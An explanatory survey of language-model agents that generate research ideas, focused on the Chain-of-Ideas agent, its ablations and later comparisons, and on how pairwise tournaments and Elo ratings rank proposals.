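# Research ideas from language-model agents: how they compare with experts' ideas, and how far pairwise tournaments can be trusted to rank them

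## What counts as a research idea, and how it can be judged before it is tested

A research idea, or proposal, is a written plan for a study that nobody has yet carried out. It identifies a problem, gives a reason to think existing methods fall short, describes a new method and usually sets out an experiment. Researchers have long written such plans for grant committees and thesis supervisors. Programs built on language models have recently begun to write them too, mostly about AI research itself, and several groups have tried to find out whether their ideas are as good as those of human experts.

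A research proposal is hard to judge because there is no known correct answer to compare it with. *Ideation Arena* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) contrasts proposals with computer code, which people can often check by running it. Checking a proposal means doing the study, which takes weeks or months, so most evaluations rely on someone's opinion of the plan instead.

### From language model to ideation agent

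A language model is a program that replies to a prompt, which is text from a user or another program, by producing new text. It relies on patterns learned from a very large body of text rather than rules written by hand. GPT, Claude and Gemini are examples. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains that training adjusts the strength of the connections in a large network of simple processing units whenever the model makes mistakes, so that its performance improves. The same report uses "AI agent" for a system that can act in the world with limited human oversight.

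An ideation agent is a program that calls a language model several times, usually with literature searches in between, and returns one or more research ideas. In successive calls, the model might write search queries, summarise the papers found, draft proposals and compare the drafts.

The searches matter because a model's own knowledge ends with its training data. The standard remedy is retrieval-augmented generation. *Large Language Models for Scientific Idea Generation* (Shahhosseini, Marioriyad and colleagues, 2025) describes how the system queries an outside source such as Semantic Scholar, a search engine for academic papers, retrieves the texts closest in meaning to the query, and adds them to the prompt. This gives the model more information without changing the model itself.

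*Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (Si, Yang and Hashimoto, Stanford, 2024) describes an agent that collected at most 120 papers before generating ideas. Its language model could search by keyword, look up a paper or fetch a paper's references. The model then scored each paper from 1 to 10 for relevance, for whether it reported experiments and for how likely it was to inspire a new project. Half of the idea-generation prompts included the titles and abstracts of ten highly ranked papers.

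Retrieval ties an idea to existing work and reduces fabrication. But a search by similarity returns closely related papers, and Shahhosseini and colleagues warn that relying heavily on them pulls ideas towards well-covered topics. *Chain of Ideas* (2024), which introduced the Chain-of-Ideas agent, argues that a model given many unsorted papers may combine things that do not belong together. In the paper's example, a model takes an idea from a method that retrains a language model on graph data and adds it to a technique that only changes the prompt.

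### What a proposal contains

Proposals need a common format so that they can be compared. The Stanford template has seven fields: a title, a problem statement, a motivation, a proposed method, a step-by-step experiment plan, test cases, and a fallback plan in case the method does not work. The motivation explains why current methods fail and why the new one might not. The experiment plan names datasets, models and measures of success. The test cases must include at least one on which an existing method fails and one on which the new method succeeds. Other studies use other layouts. The Chain-of-Ideas agent, for instance, writes up motivation, novelty and method and then produces a separate experiment design.

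A judge sees only the write-up, so good writing can make a weak idea look stronger. Si and colleagues gave the same template to people and to their agent, then had a language model rewrite every proposal in one style. One of the researchers checked that the human proposals had kept their content. This addresses differences in tone but not in the amount of material, since the agent's proposals averaged about 1,190 words and the experts' about 900.

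### The usual criteria

Shahhosseini and colleagues start from a definition of creativity that requires both novelty and value, since a novel idea may be arbitrary and a valuable one may repeat what people already know. Evaluations of research ideas keep novelty as one criterion and split value into several. The wording of these criteria varies between studies more than their shared labels suggest.

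| Criterion | What the judge has to decide | How studies differ |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | Does the problem or method differ from existing work in a way that matters? | Si and colleagues encouraged reviewers to search online; Chen and colleagues told judges not to consult outside papers |
| Significance or excitement | Would the result matter to other researchers? | Si and colleagues use "excitement", with a top score for work that would transform the field |
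| Feasibility | Could someone carry out the plan with realistic time, data and equipment? | Si and colleagues specify a typical computer science PhD student with one to two months and few graphics processors |
| Clarity | Is the proposal well organised and easy to follow? | *Chain of Ideas* includes it; Chen and colleagues use specificity, the amount of concrete technical detail |
| Expected effectiveness | Is the method likely to beat existing ones? | Chen and colleagues leave it out |

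The difference over novelty matters most, because a judge who may not search can report only whether an idea looks new compared with the papers supplied and what the judge remembers. In the Stanford study, 80 of the 298 reviews linked to existing papers to show why a method was not novel, so reviewers evidently found a good deal of earlier work by searching. Clarity depends more on the write-up than on the idea, and expected effectiveness is a prediction.

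In most studies, judges also give an overall verdict. Chen and colleagues asked their judges which idea they would rather invest time and resources in. Si and colleagues tied their overall score to the chance of acceptance at a major AI conference.

A proposal can do well on some criteria and badly on others. Suppose a researcher wants chatbots to admit ignorance more often when people ask medical questions in Quechua, a family of languages spoken in the Andes. The plan is to recruit 300 Quechua-speaking nurses, have each of them mark 1,000 chatbot answers as safe or unsafe, and retrain the model on the marks. If nobody has tried this, the idea is novel. The problem is also important, the plan is easy to follow, and the method would probably work. But the project is nearly impossible for an ordinary laboratory, which could not recruit the nurses. Replacing them with a second language model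 would cut the project to a few weeks and make it much more feasible. It would also lower the expected effectiveness, because the second model may understand Quechua no better than the first.

Si and colleagues calculated correlations between their reviewers' scores, where 1 means that two scores rise and fall together perfectly and 0 means that they have no linear relation. The overall score correlated at 0.854 with excitement and 0.725 with novelty, but at only 0.097 with feasibility. The overall score in that study therefore gives almost no information about whether anyone could do the work.

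### Scoring, choosing and carrying out

The most familiar way to judge an idea is to score it. On the Stanford form, a novelty score of 5 meant the differences from existing work were too small for a new paper, and a 6 meant they were probably large enough. A score on a fixed scale can show whether an idea is worth pursuing at all, which a ranking cannot. But scoring works only if judges use the scale alike, and some people are more lenient than others. Si and colleagues found that language models were poorly calibrated when predicting the review scores of conference papers, but better at picking which of two papers the conference had accepted.

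*Chain of Ideas* cites this finding as its reason for using pairwise comparison, in which a judge sees two ideas and names the better one or declares a tie. Because the same judge sees both ideas, leniency has largely no effect on the result. The verdict doesn't show how good either idea is, however, so a useless proposal can beat a worse one. Chen and colleagues gave their judges a "Both Bad" option for such cases, though their main ranking counts it as a draw. A judge may also favour whichever idea comes first, which is called position bias, so *Chain of Ideas* had its model judge each pair twice, with the order reversed. Many verdicts can be combined into a rating, such as an Elo score, in which the gap between two entrants gives the expected chance that one beats the other.

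Either task can go to a person or to a model judge, a language model given the criteria and the proposals in its prompt. Model judges are attractive because expert time is scarce, but both kinds of judge work from the same write-up, without the experiment's results.

Researchers can test an idea only by executing it, which means writing the code, running the experiments and reporting the results. In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) had 43 researchers each carry out one randomly assigned idea, written either by an expert or by the Stanford agent. The researchers spent 103 hours on average and handed in their code and a short paper, which other experts reviewed without knowing where the idea came from.

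Before execution, reviewers often assumed the ideas would work, and one wrote that a proposal would make a solid paper if its experiments succeeded. After execution, almost all reviewers considered how well the method had performed. They also noticed missing comparisons with earlier methods, weak measurements and heavy computing requirements, which reviewers of the proposals alone had mostly overlooked. Scores for the agent's ideas fell significantly more between the two rounds than scores for the experts' ideas.

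Testing ideas by executing them also has weaknesses. Of the 66 people who started, 43 finished. All the ideas concerned new ways of prompting language models, a topic chosen partly because such projects are cheap to run. The researchers changed about three experimental details per project. For six of the agent's ideas, they replaced a planned human evaluation with an automatic one, much as in the Quechua example, although excluding those six did not change the study's conclusions. Each idea was tried only once, by one researcher, so a poor result may reflect the attempt rather than the idea. The final measure was still a reviewer's score, though a better-informed one.

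### Agreement, chance and consistency

Researchers usually test a judge by measuring its agreement with another judge, which is the share of comparisons on which both pick the same winner. Agreement needs to be compared with the level expected by chance. If the only choices are A and B, a coin flip matches an expert's choice on half of the pairs, whatever the expert prefers, so chance agreement is 50%. Chance agreement is higher if the judges share a bias. Two judges who ignore the content and independently pick the first idea 70% of the time will agree on 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58% of pairs.

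Ties complicate the sum. If judges may also declare a tie, all three verdicts are equally likely and only identical verdicts count, chance falls to one third. Chen and colleagues count ties as half a vote, and their chance levels run from 50.57% to 51.85%, depending on the criterion. Those figures fit a guesser who calls ties as often as the experts do, earns a full point for an identical verdict and earns half a point when only one side calls a tie. If *t* is the share of ties and wins divide evenly between the two positions, the expected score is

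1/2 + *t*²/2.

Experts called a tie on 10.62% of pairs for overall quality, which adds about 0.56 percentage points to 50%. For significance, they called a tie on 19.24% of pairs, which adds about 1.85 points. Studies treat ties differently, so 65% in one may not mean the same as 65% in another.

Experts agree with each other far less than 100% of the time, so the top of the scale needs as much care as the bottom. Si and colleagues randomly split the reviewers of their proposals in half, used one half's scores to pick the best and worst quarters of the ideas, and checked the result against the other half's scores. Agreement was 56.1%, even though the middling ideas had been left out. By the same measure, agreement was 66.0% in a 2021 experiment at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS and 71.9% for papers about language models submitted to another such conference, ICLR, in 2024. The difference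 is most likely because the conference reviewers were judging finished papers with results.

A judge can be consistent without agreeing with experts, and consistency is easier to achieve. A judge that always picks the longer proposal will give the same verdict in either order, but will be wrong whenever the shorter one is better. Chen and colleagues tested model judges on 500 comparisons with the order of the two ideas swapped. Qwen3-Max, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, kept its verdict 92.5% of the time but scored only 66.9% against the experts' choices. OpenAI's older GPT-4o kept its verdict about half as often (45.0%), yet its score was only about four points lower (62.6%).

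Si and colleagues warn that using a model as a judge may trade variance for bias: its verdicts may vary less than human reviewers' because it relies on some superficial feature of the text. Collecting more verdicts from the same model averages out its random errors but does not remove this bias.

### Two questions that need separate answers

A study can show whether agents' ideas match experts' ideas only if its score, tournament or model judge can detect a difference between them. Logically, that ability has to be established first, though papers don't always address it first. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) notes that the quality of model judges varies substantially from task to task, so each use needs checking against human judgments.

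That paper also compares the overall spread of model-written ideas with the spread found in human papers. An agent could write a hundred proposals, each as good as an expert's, that were all variations on one theme. Pairwise comparisons would not reveal this repetition, because no judge sees more than two proposals at a time.

Random errors in judging also push every contest towards an even split, so a judge who is mostly guessing will tend to rate agents' and experts' ideas about equal. A finding that the ideas are "comparable" is therefore only as credible as the evidence that the same judge could have detected a difference in quality.

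## How the Chain-of-Ideas agent turns papers into an idea

The Chain-of-Ideas (CoI) agent generates research ideas by tracing how a field developed. Researchers who know a field well can usually say which method came first, where it fell short and what the next group did about it. The agent imitates this knowledge by building a short chain of papers, each of which should improve on the one before, and then prompts a language model to propose the next step. A team mainly from Alibaba's DAMO Academy and Zhejiang University described it in *Chain of Ideas*, a 2024 preprint that appeared at the language-processing conference EMNLP in November 2025.

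The agent builds several chains, writes an idea from each, selects the best one and designs an experiment for it. In the main tests, GPT-4o did most of this work, while the cheaper GPT-4o-mini read and summarised full papers. Semantic Scholar supplied the papers.

### Building a chain

The user enters a topic, and the model turns it into search queries, preferably one for the whole topic and others for separate aspects of it. Each query starts its own chain of papers, and the main tests used three chains. The top search result becomes the chain's anchor paper, and the chain grows from there to both earlier and later papers.

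To extend the chain forward, the agent collects papers that cite the anchor and compares the embedding of each one with a single embedding of the topic joined to the anchor's abstract. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents the meaning of a text, so texts on similar subjects have similar lists. The agent adds the paper with the most similar embedding to the chain, then repeats the search from that paper.

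To extend the chain backward, the model reads the whole anchor paper and picks its three most relevant references. These can be works the paper built on directly, methods it used for comparison, or studies of the same topic. Among equally relevant references, the prompt gives priority to newer ones. The best reference becomes the previous link in the chain, and the model reads that paper in the same way.

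The two directions differ because reading every citing paper would take a lot of computation. A paper's reference list is short, and its text explains what the authors took from each source. The papers that cite it can be far more numerous, so the agent uses a similarity measure instead of reading them all. The forward links therefore rest on weaker evidence, since a high similarity shows that a later paper covers the same subject but not that it improves on the earlier one.

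Several rules stop the search:

- In either direction, it ends when the chain reaches a preset length, which was five papers in the main tests.
- It also ends when the model finds no relevant paper to add.
- The backward search ends at any paper with more than 1,000 citations, on the reasoning that such a milestone is a good place for the chain to begin.

The finished chain is a sequence of ideas, one per paper:

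I₋M → … → I₀ → … → I_N

Here I₀ is the anchor paper's idea, M is the number of earlier papers and N is the number of later ones, so the chain has M + N + 1 ideas.

The relevance test is lenient. The model is instructed to accept any paper with reference value for the topic, even if the paper's own topic is somewhat different. In a sample of 50 chains containing 213 papers, GPT-4o classed 29.64% of the papers as coming from a different field than the topic. *Chain of Ideas* presents this as a sign that the agent can draw on several disciplines, but it could also mean that some chains stray from the topic.

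### From the chain to a proposal

As the model reads each paper, it summarises the idea and its limitations, describes the experiments, and lists key entities (datasets, models, measures and technical terms) with a short definition of each. It then writes a trend summary, which explains how each later paper in the chain built on the one before it and why the change helped.

Next, the agent prompts the model for a future trend. The prompt contains the chain, the trend summary and the entities, with instructions to study how experts moved from one method to the next and to continue in the same manner. It also suggests looking for situations in which a method works poorly, borrowing a solution from a similar problem elsewhere, or examining one part of a method that could be changed. The model's answer is a general direction for research.

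A separate prompt turns this direction into an idea. The model writes the motivation, the novelty and the method in turn, then combines them. For the novelty, it must name existing approaches and list at least three contributions. According to *Chain of Ideas*, this gradual approach produces more detailed ideas.

The agent then checks whether somebody has already published the idea. It retrieves related papers and prompts a model to compare them with the draft. The model should reject the draft only if it is close enough to an existing paper to count as identical. In that case the agent writes another draft, using a prompt that includes the rejected ideas as examples to avoid. Passing the check means only that the model found no duplicate among the retrieved papers.

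Once each branch has produced one idea, the model compares these ideas in pairs, and the agent keeps the one with the highest share of wins. According to the *Chain of Ideas* preprint, the comparisons follow the same method as Idea Arena, the tournament the team built to evaluate ideation agents. The CoI agent therefore chooses its tournament entry with a judge very similar to the one that later scores it.

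To design the experiment, the model receives the winning idea and the entities, along with experiments from the chain's papers as examples. A second prompt has the model check the plan for missing details and judge whether the experiment would really test the idea. If this review exposes a gap, the agent can search for more papers before revising the plan. The team allowed only one round of revision to save money, and estimated that an idea with its experiment costs about $0.50.

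### The paper's worked example

The example in *Chain of Ideas* starts from the topic of making language models better at solving problems. One search query returns a paper on tree of thoughts as the anchor. The forward search adds graph of thoughts. The backward search adds self-consistency, and then chain-of-thought prompting. All four are techniques for getting a better answer from a model without retraining it:

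1. Chain-of-thought prompting has the model write out its reasoning step by step before it answers.
2. Self-consistency has it reason through the same question several times and takes the most common answer.
3. Tree of thoughts lets the reasoning branch at intermediate steps, so that the model can compare partial solutions and continue with the promising ones.
4. Graph of thoughts also lets separate branches merge.

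The trend summary explains each step in this sequence. Chain-of-thought prompting originally used greedy decoding, in which the model always picks the most likely next word and so follows a single line of reasoning. Self-consistency was a response to the poor results of this approach on complex problems. Later techniques replaced separate lines of reasoning with a tree and then with a graph.

From this history, the model predicts two directions for future work: adapting the structure of the reasoning to the problem, and reducing the computation needed to get an answer. The final idea, "Dynamic Problem-Specific Thought Network", follows the first direction. Its motivation is that a structure fixed in advance, whether a line, a tree or a graph, may not suit the problem. The proposed method would choose an initial structure based on the problem description, then change it during the reasoning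 if intermediate results suggest that another would work better. The experiment would compare the method with chain-of-thought prompting, with and without self-consistency.

In the paper's illustration, this idea won 75% of its comparisons, and the ideas from the other two branches won 50% and 25% of theirs. These figures are consistent with a tournament in which each pair of ideas is compared twice, once in each order.

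In all four techniques in the example, a person fixes the form of the reasoning beforehand. The chain makes this shared assumption easier to notice by putting the papers side by side in order. The resulting idea is fairly cautious, since it takes a visible trend one step further.

The chain in the paper's second example is weaker. The topic is using language-model agents to generate research ideas without human participation, and the chain begins with a 2021 paper on generating molecules. It continues with a system that plans and runs laboratory experiments, a study of hypothesis generation in social science, an ideation agent called ResearchAgent, and the Stanford comparison of model and expert ideas. A system that runs experiments is not really an improved molecule generator, but the trend summary describes this first step as "a significant shift" towards automating research. The trend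 prompt requires an account of progress between every neighbouring pair, so the model supplies one even when the papers are only loosely related.

The agent used this chain to propose "EvoResearchAgent", which would treat research ideas like a population of organisms. It would select the best ideas, combine parts of them, make small changes and repeat the process. The proposal's motivation cites the Stanford study's finding that model-written ideas lack diversity, so that study, the last paper in the chain, clearly shaped the proposal.

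The retrieved papers may also steer the agent away from harmful ideas. The team entered the topic "Development of highly addictive and lethal drugs" and generated ten ideas, all about predicting, preventing or treating addiction and substance abuse. The paper attributes this partly to the underlying model's safety training and partly to the published literature, which mostly treats its subjects constructively. A second unsafe topic, the weaponisation of AI, led to ideas about ethics, safety and transparency. The team tested only these two topics and did not try to evade the safeguards.

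There is little evidence that the agent works outside AI, since all its formal tests used AI topics. The paper prints a proposal on room-temperature superconductivity to show that the agent is versatile, but much of it is unreadable. After a coherent opening, the methodology turns into strings of unrelated words, such as "starch selective realism".

### What happens without a part of the agent

The CoI team ran an ablation study, which removes one part of a system at a time to find out how much that part contributes. One version had no chain and worked from retrieved papers in no particular order, another skipped the prediction of future trends, and a third left out the entity definitions. The team also tried much simpler methods: asking the model to draft an idea step by step, giving it the titles and abstracts of ten related papers (plain retrieval), and doing both.

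Every version played 50 matches against the full agent, with two points for a win, one for a tie and none for a loss. A version that scored 50 out of 100 therefore did as well as the full agent. GPT-4o judged the matches, because it had agreed with human experts more often than the other models the team tried.

| Criterion | No chain | No future trends | No entities | Plain retrieval | Step-by-step prompting | Retrieval plus step-by-step |
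|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 41 | 40 | 46 | 8 | 4 | 20 |
| Significance | 39 | 43 | 49 | 7 | 1 | 21 |
| Clarity | 44 | 51 | 42 | 23 | 14 | 40 |
| Feasibility | 49 | 53 | 47 | 44 | 25 | 48 |
| Expected effectiveness | 39 | 44 | 43 | 7 | 0 | 18 |
| Average | 42.4 | 46.2 | 45.4 | 17.8 | 8.8 | 29.4 |

Removing the chain weakened the ideas more than the other two ablations did, mainly in significance, expected effectiveness and novelty. Feasibility hardly changed. Removing future trends made the ideas less novel, and removing entities reduced their clarity and expected effectiveness.

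These differences are small for 50 matches. The paper gives no margin of error, so the estimate that follows is independent of it. Suppose two agents are equally good. Each match then yields one point on average, and the result is one point away from that average unless the match is a tie. If *t* is the share of ties, the total over 50 matches has a standard deviation of

√(50 × (1 − *t*)).

That is 7.1 points if there are no ties and 6.3 if a fifth of the matches are ties. Equally good agents would thus often finish up to about 7 points from parity on a single criterion, and chance would be an unlikely explanation only for a gap of about 14 points or more. The largest gap in the three ablations was 11 points.

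Averaging over the five criteria probably removes only a little of this noise, since all five verdicts come from the same reading of the same two ideas. The standard deviation of the average is between 3.2 points, if the errors are independent, and 7.1, if they are perfectly correlated. Removing the chain lowers the average by 7.6 points, or 1.1 to 2.4 standard deviations, which suggests that the chain helps but is not conclusive. The drops of 3.8 points without future trends and 4.6 without entities are weaker evidence that those parts help.

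When future trends were removed, clarity and feasibility rose slightly, by 1 and 3 points. *Chain of Ideas* attributes these gains to variability in the evaluation, which is reasonable for changes this small. But the paper treats the losses of 8 and 7 points when entities were removed as real effects, although chance alone could produce losses of that size fairly often.

The team also varied the maximum chain length. Ratings improved substantially between no chain and a chain of three papers, kept improving up to five, and then levelled off. The three-paper chain did better than the version with no chain, even though that version used five retrieved papers. The team concluded that a clear account of how a field developed matters more than the amount of literature.

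The number of branches mattered less. Ratings tended to rise only slightly as it went from one to four. The paper attributes this to bad chains being rare, since extra branches mainly protect against them. With a single branch, the agent has no rival ideas to choose from, yet it still did nearly as well, so picking the idea that a similar judge prefers in the selection step cannot explain much of its success.

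### How much of the advantage comes from the chain

The version without a chain scored 42.4, while plain retrieval scored 17.8. Both gave the model papers in no particular order, but only the version without a chain also had the entities, the future trends, the gradual writing and the novelty check. On these scores, the chain accounts for 7.6 of the 32.2 points that separate plain retrieval from the full agent, or about a quarter. Converted to Elo ratings, the gaps are about 53 and 266 points, and the chain's share is a fifth.

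A simple prompt change that added step-by-step drafting to plain retrieval had a larger effect, raising its score by 11.6 points, from 17.8 to 29.4.

These shares are rough, partly because the contributions of the parts don't simply add up. The drops from the three ablations total 16 points, half of the gap to plain retrieval. The other half could come from parts the team never removed, such as the gradual writing or the novelty check. Or the chain and the future trends may supply some of the same information, so that removing either one does little harm while the other remains. The team can't distinguish these explanations by removing one part at a time.

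The tests also do not isolate the effect of the papers' order. The agent finds the papers in a chain by following citations, so they differ from those found by an ordinary search, and the chain's advantage may come from better selection of papers. A direct test would give the model the same five papers once in order and once shuffled, but *Chain of Ideas* does not report one.

The closest experiment is in *Ground, Iterate, Trace* by Yu, Zou and colleagues (2026). Their agent stores the literature as a network of problems, methods, results and limitations, and labels each link with the relationship between the two items. The researchers shuffled the labels and left everything else unchanged. On a ten-point scale for the novelty of the method, the original version scored 0.04 points lower than the shuffled one with one language model and 0.19 higher with another, and neither difference was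 significant. None of the nine reduced versions of their agent differed reliably from the full version on this measure after correction for the number of comparisons. Yu and colleagues shuffled labels rather than reordering a chain, and they did not run the CoI agent, but their result is a reason not to assume that structure helps just because it seems sensible.

Using GPT-4o as the judge probably exaggerates the CoI agent's lead over plain retrieval. GPT-4o also wrote the ideas and chose among the branches, and it may favour the detailed proposals that writing in steps produces. Ten human experts judged matches in Idea Arena too, though no human judged the ablations. The experts also preferred the CoI agent, but by 65 Elo points, compared with 177 when GPT-4o judged.

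### Other ways to use the literature

ResearchAgent (Baek and colleagues, 2024) starts from a core paper. It adds that paper's references and related concepts from a knowledge graph, a network of connected concepts. It then writes a problem, a method and an experiment, and other copies of the language model review them. *Distill, Debate, Discover* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used ResearchAgent in a comparison, with five reviewers commenting on each part and the agent revising each part twice.

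*Chain of Ideas* criticizes ResearchAgent for taking in papers from the whole citation network without selecting among them. It gives an example idea from each agent on adapting language models to medicine. ResearchAgent proposed further training on Chinese medical texts combined with chain-of-thought prompting. The CoI agent proposed simulated consultations, repeated feedback from medical professionals and a step in which the model checks its own answers. The paper calls the CoI agent's idea more thoughtful. That idea would also be harder to carry out, since medical professionals would have to review the model's answers repeatedly. A single pair of examples, chosen by the CoI agent's own developers, is weak evidence that its ideas are better in general.

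SciMON, an agent that Wang and colleagues described in 2023, pursues novelty more directly than the CoI agent, whose novelty check rejects only near-copies. SciMON compares each draft with existing papers by embedding similarity and revises it until the similarity is low. *Agentic-Ideation* (2026) describes SciMON as explicitly optimising for novelty. These revisions can move a draft away from earlier papers by making it strange or vague, without making it a better idea.

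Other agents simulate a research group. Virtual Scientists, or VirSci, creates team members from the profiles of real researchers. *EvoSci* (2026) lists VirSci's stages as assembling the team, discussing a topic, generating ideas, assessing how innovative they are and writing a summary. The team chooses its own topic, which makes VirSci difficult to compare with agents that are given one, so Ma and colleagues left it out of their comparison.

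InsightAgents simulates a team of experts who draw on different lines of research. It starts from one paper and follows Semantic Scholar's recommendations through three rounds, keeping at most 51 papers. A language model divides these papers into three lines of research and writes an "insight" for each, covering how the approaches developed, what they assume and what remains unresolved. Each insight becomes one expert's background knowledge.

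The three experts each propose a research problem and rank the candidates, giving three points to first place, two to second and one to third. They then develop a method for the winning problem. A moderator merges their contributions into a shared draft, and a critic who sees the draft but not the full discussion points out its weaknesses. After three rounds of debate, the moderator writes the final proposal.

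The ablations of InsightAgents suggest that discussion and revision contribute more than the way the papers are organised. On 30 topics, with Claude Opus 4.8 as the judge and 50 again meaning parity, a version whose experts read ordinary abstracts instead of insights scored 47.3. A version that wrote its insights from memory, with no retrieval, scored 49.5. With so few topics, a difference of 2 or 3 points is too small to interpret. When a single agent did all the work without a debate, the score fell much further, to 33.0, with only 11.7 for expected effectiveness and 19.2 for novelty. However, that version also had less opportunity to revise, because it selected the problem, wrote the draft and corrected it in a single response.

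A judge can also miss how few sources a proposal cites and how old they are. Proposals from the version without retrieval cited about two works on average, typically from 2021, while the full agent's cited between three and four, typically from 2026. Ma and colleagues suspect that the judge liked the older material partly because it was familiar.

Another objection to the chain is that fields rarely develop along one line. *Tree-of-Ideas* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) traces citations back from recent papers along several lines at once. For each citation, a model records which gap the later paper filled and which remained. The agent then looks for gaps that several lines share, or for a method in one line that could fill a gap in another.

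The paper's example concerns diffusion models, which generate data by learning to reverse a process that gradually adds noise. Two lines of research had improved the reversal, but both still used a fixed procedure for adding the noise. The agent proposed learning that procedure from data. If it had built a chain of papers from only one line, the fixed procedure could have looked like one group's choice rather than something both lines shared.

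In that study's ablations, three model judges gave the full tree an average score of 6.27 out of 10. Keeping only the longest path from each recent paper, which turns the tree into a chain, reduced the score to 5.85. Using the recent papers with no history reduced it to 4.77, so the chain kept most of the tree's benefit. Removing the notes about gaps reduced the score to 5.55, a bigger loss than reducing the tree to a chain. What the model records about each step therefore seems to matter at least as much as how many paths it follows.

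In *Graphs of Research*, Gao, Xia and colleagues (2026) used the history of a field to train a model, rather than only to prompt one. They collected a paper's references and the works those references cited, then built a network of how the works were related, using signals such as how often and where one cited another. They trained a small language model to predict the original paper's idea from this network. Model judges preferred its ideas to those of agents that used GPT-4o.

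All these methods learn from published papers, which leave out most of what happened during the research. In *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), Li and Chen argue that this missing record matters and propose a format for it, the Research Progress Graph. The graph stores each version of an idea, the reasons for each change, and the experimental results, insights, obstacles and literature searches.

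One of their cases is a project on turning tables into text with only a few hundred training examples. The researchers began with a network that could either write its own words or copy them from the table. They found that it could easily learn to copy from so few examples, but not to write fluently, so they kept the copying part and replaced the rest with a pretrained language model. A chain of published papers would contain the final design but not the result that led to it. This limits the CoI agent in particular, because its prompt asks the model to learn how experts moved from one method to the next.

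Li and Chen compared their format with how 35 existing agents represent research, and none of the agents kept a full record of what changed, what evidence prompted the change and why. In a blind study, they also gave a judge pairs of versions of the same idea, one that the researchers had carried out and one untested rewrite. Reading only the text, the judge preferred the untested version in 10 of 26 pairs, and access to a literature search did not prevent this.

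### The CoI agent in later comparisons

Several later studies used the CoI agent as a baseline. *GoAI* (2025), whose agent works from a graph of papers, reports novelty and significance as its strengths in a comparison with the CoI agent. *SciAtlas* (2026) used the CoI agent to represent methods that follow the development of a field. *EvoSci* also included it, but expanded its name to "Chain-of-Insight" and credited it to the Chinese University of Hong Kong. These errors leave some doubt about how faithfully *EvoSci* reproduced the original agent.

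Two comparisons from 2026 give detailed but conflicting results. Li and colleagues ran every agent on the same language model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and generated 30 ideas per method on six AI topics. Three model judges and five human researchers scored the ideas from 1 to 10 on novelty, significance, groundedness in earlier work, feasibility and expected effectiveness.

| Source of the ideas | Average from model judges | Average from human experts |
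|---|---|---|
| Published papers | 6.29 | 6.55 |
| Tree-of-Ideas | 6.27 | 6.62 |
| ResearchAgent | 5.36 | 6.06 |
| AI-Scientist (built to automate research from idea to paper) | 5.33 | 6.08 |
| CoI agent | 5.25 | 6.71 |
| Plain retrieval | 5.21 | 6.00 |
| Topic only, no literature | 4.70 | 5.68 |

The human experts gave the CoI agent the highest average score, slightly above Tree-of-Ideas and the ideas from published papers. These leads are too small to mean much with five experts and six topics. The agent's lead of about 0.7 points over plain retrieval is more substantial, but the model judges rated those two methods about equally.

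The CoI agent did badly in the study by Ma and colleagues, which covered 100 topics in language processing. They ran it on a much newer model, GPT-5.6 Luna, against InsightAgents, ResearchAgent and the idea-writing stage of AI Scientist-v2, a successor to AI-Scientist. Two language models judged the proposals in pairs. In the main setting, the CoI agent had the lowest average Elo scores from the two judges, 753 and 734, compared with 888 and 882 for ResearchAgent, 1,072 and 1,122 for AI Scientist-v2, and 1,288 and 1,262 for InsightAgents. The CoI agent's weakest criterion was expected effectiveness, although both judges rated its ideas as slightly more feasible than ResearchAgent's.

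The setup may have put the CoI agent at a disadvantage. It used one chain instead of three, though its own width test suggests this makes little difference. More importantly, the judges saw its final idea without the experiment design, while ResearchAgent's entry included an experiment. A judge who has to guess whether a method will work could easily mark down a proposal that doesn't include a way to test it.

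Newer language models may also need less help from a chain. AI Scientist-v2 came second with a much simpler procedure that averaged fewer than two literature searches per idea. But the two studies differ in their language models, topics, judges and scoring methods, so they cannot show which of these differences lowered the CoI agent's position.

The human checks do not resolve the conflict either. Ma and colleagues had two researchers rank the proposals for ten topics, and these researchers and the model judges preferred opposite proposals in at most 10% of the comparisons examined. But all of those comparisons involved InsightAgents, so they support its lead without testing whether experts would also have put the CoI agent below ResearchAgent. The five experts in the Tree-of-Ideas study put the CoI agent above ResearchAgent.

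## How pairwise verdicts become a ranking

To rank many ideas by pairwise comparison, researchers have to choose a tournament format, which determines which ideas are compared with each other, and a rating method, which turns the verdicts into scores.

### Round robins and Swiss tournaments

In a round robin, every entrant meets every other entrant once. For *n* entrants that takes *n*(*n* − 1)/2 comparisons, or 19,900 for 200 ideas. Two hundred is a realistic number because the Stanford agent drafted 4,000 ideas per topic, and about 5% remained after it removed near-duplicates.

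A Swiss tournament, a format common in chess, runs for a fixed number of rounds. In the version that Si and colleagues used, the winner of each comparison gains a point, and each round pairs ideas with similar totals. With 200 ideas, each round has 100 comparisons, so five rounds take 500, about a fortieth of the number in a round robin. Judging every pair in both orders doubles the number of comparisons in either format.

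The Swiss format saves work by skipping most contests between strong and weak ideas, whose results are easy to predict. But the ranking is coarse, because five rounds allow only six totals, from 0 to 5. Half of the unbeaten ideas lose in each round, so about six of the 200 finish tied on five wins. About 125 finish with two or three wins. These totals are good enough for drawing up a shortlist, but they are little help in deciding whether an idea belongs in 60th place or 120th.

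### Elo ratings

The Elo system, which the chess player Arpad Elo devised for ranking other players, gives each entrant a rating and adjusts it after every match. If *d* is an entrant's rating minus its opponent's, its expected score is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400)).

A win counts as 1, a tie as ½ and a loss as 0. After a match with actual score S, the rating changes as follows:

new rating = old rating + K × (S − E)

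The constant K limits how far one result can move a rating. *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment* (Huang and Zhou, 2026) used the conventional value of 32 to rank conference papers.

Suppose idea A has a rating of 1,250 and idea B has 1,150. The 100-point gap gives A an expected score of 0.64. If A wins, it gains 32 × (1 − 0.64), or about 11.5 points, and B loses the same amount. If B wins, it takes 20.5 points from A, because that result is less expected. If they tie, A loses 4.5 points to B.

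Only differences between ratings have a meaning. A rating of 1,250 says nothing about quality until one knows who else took part.

| Rating gap | Expected score of the higher-rated entrant |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 14 | 52% |
| 65 | 59% |
| 177 | 73% |
| 400 | 91% |
| 464 | 94% |

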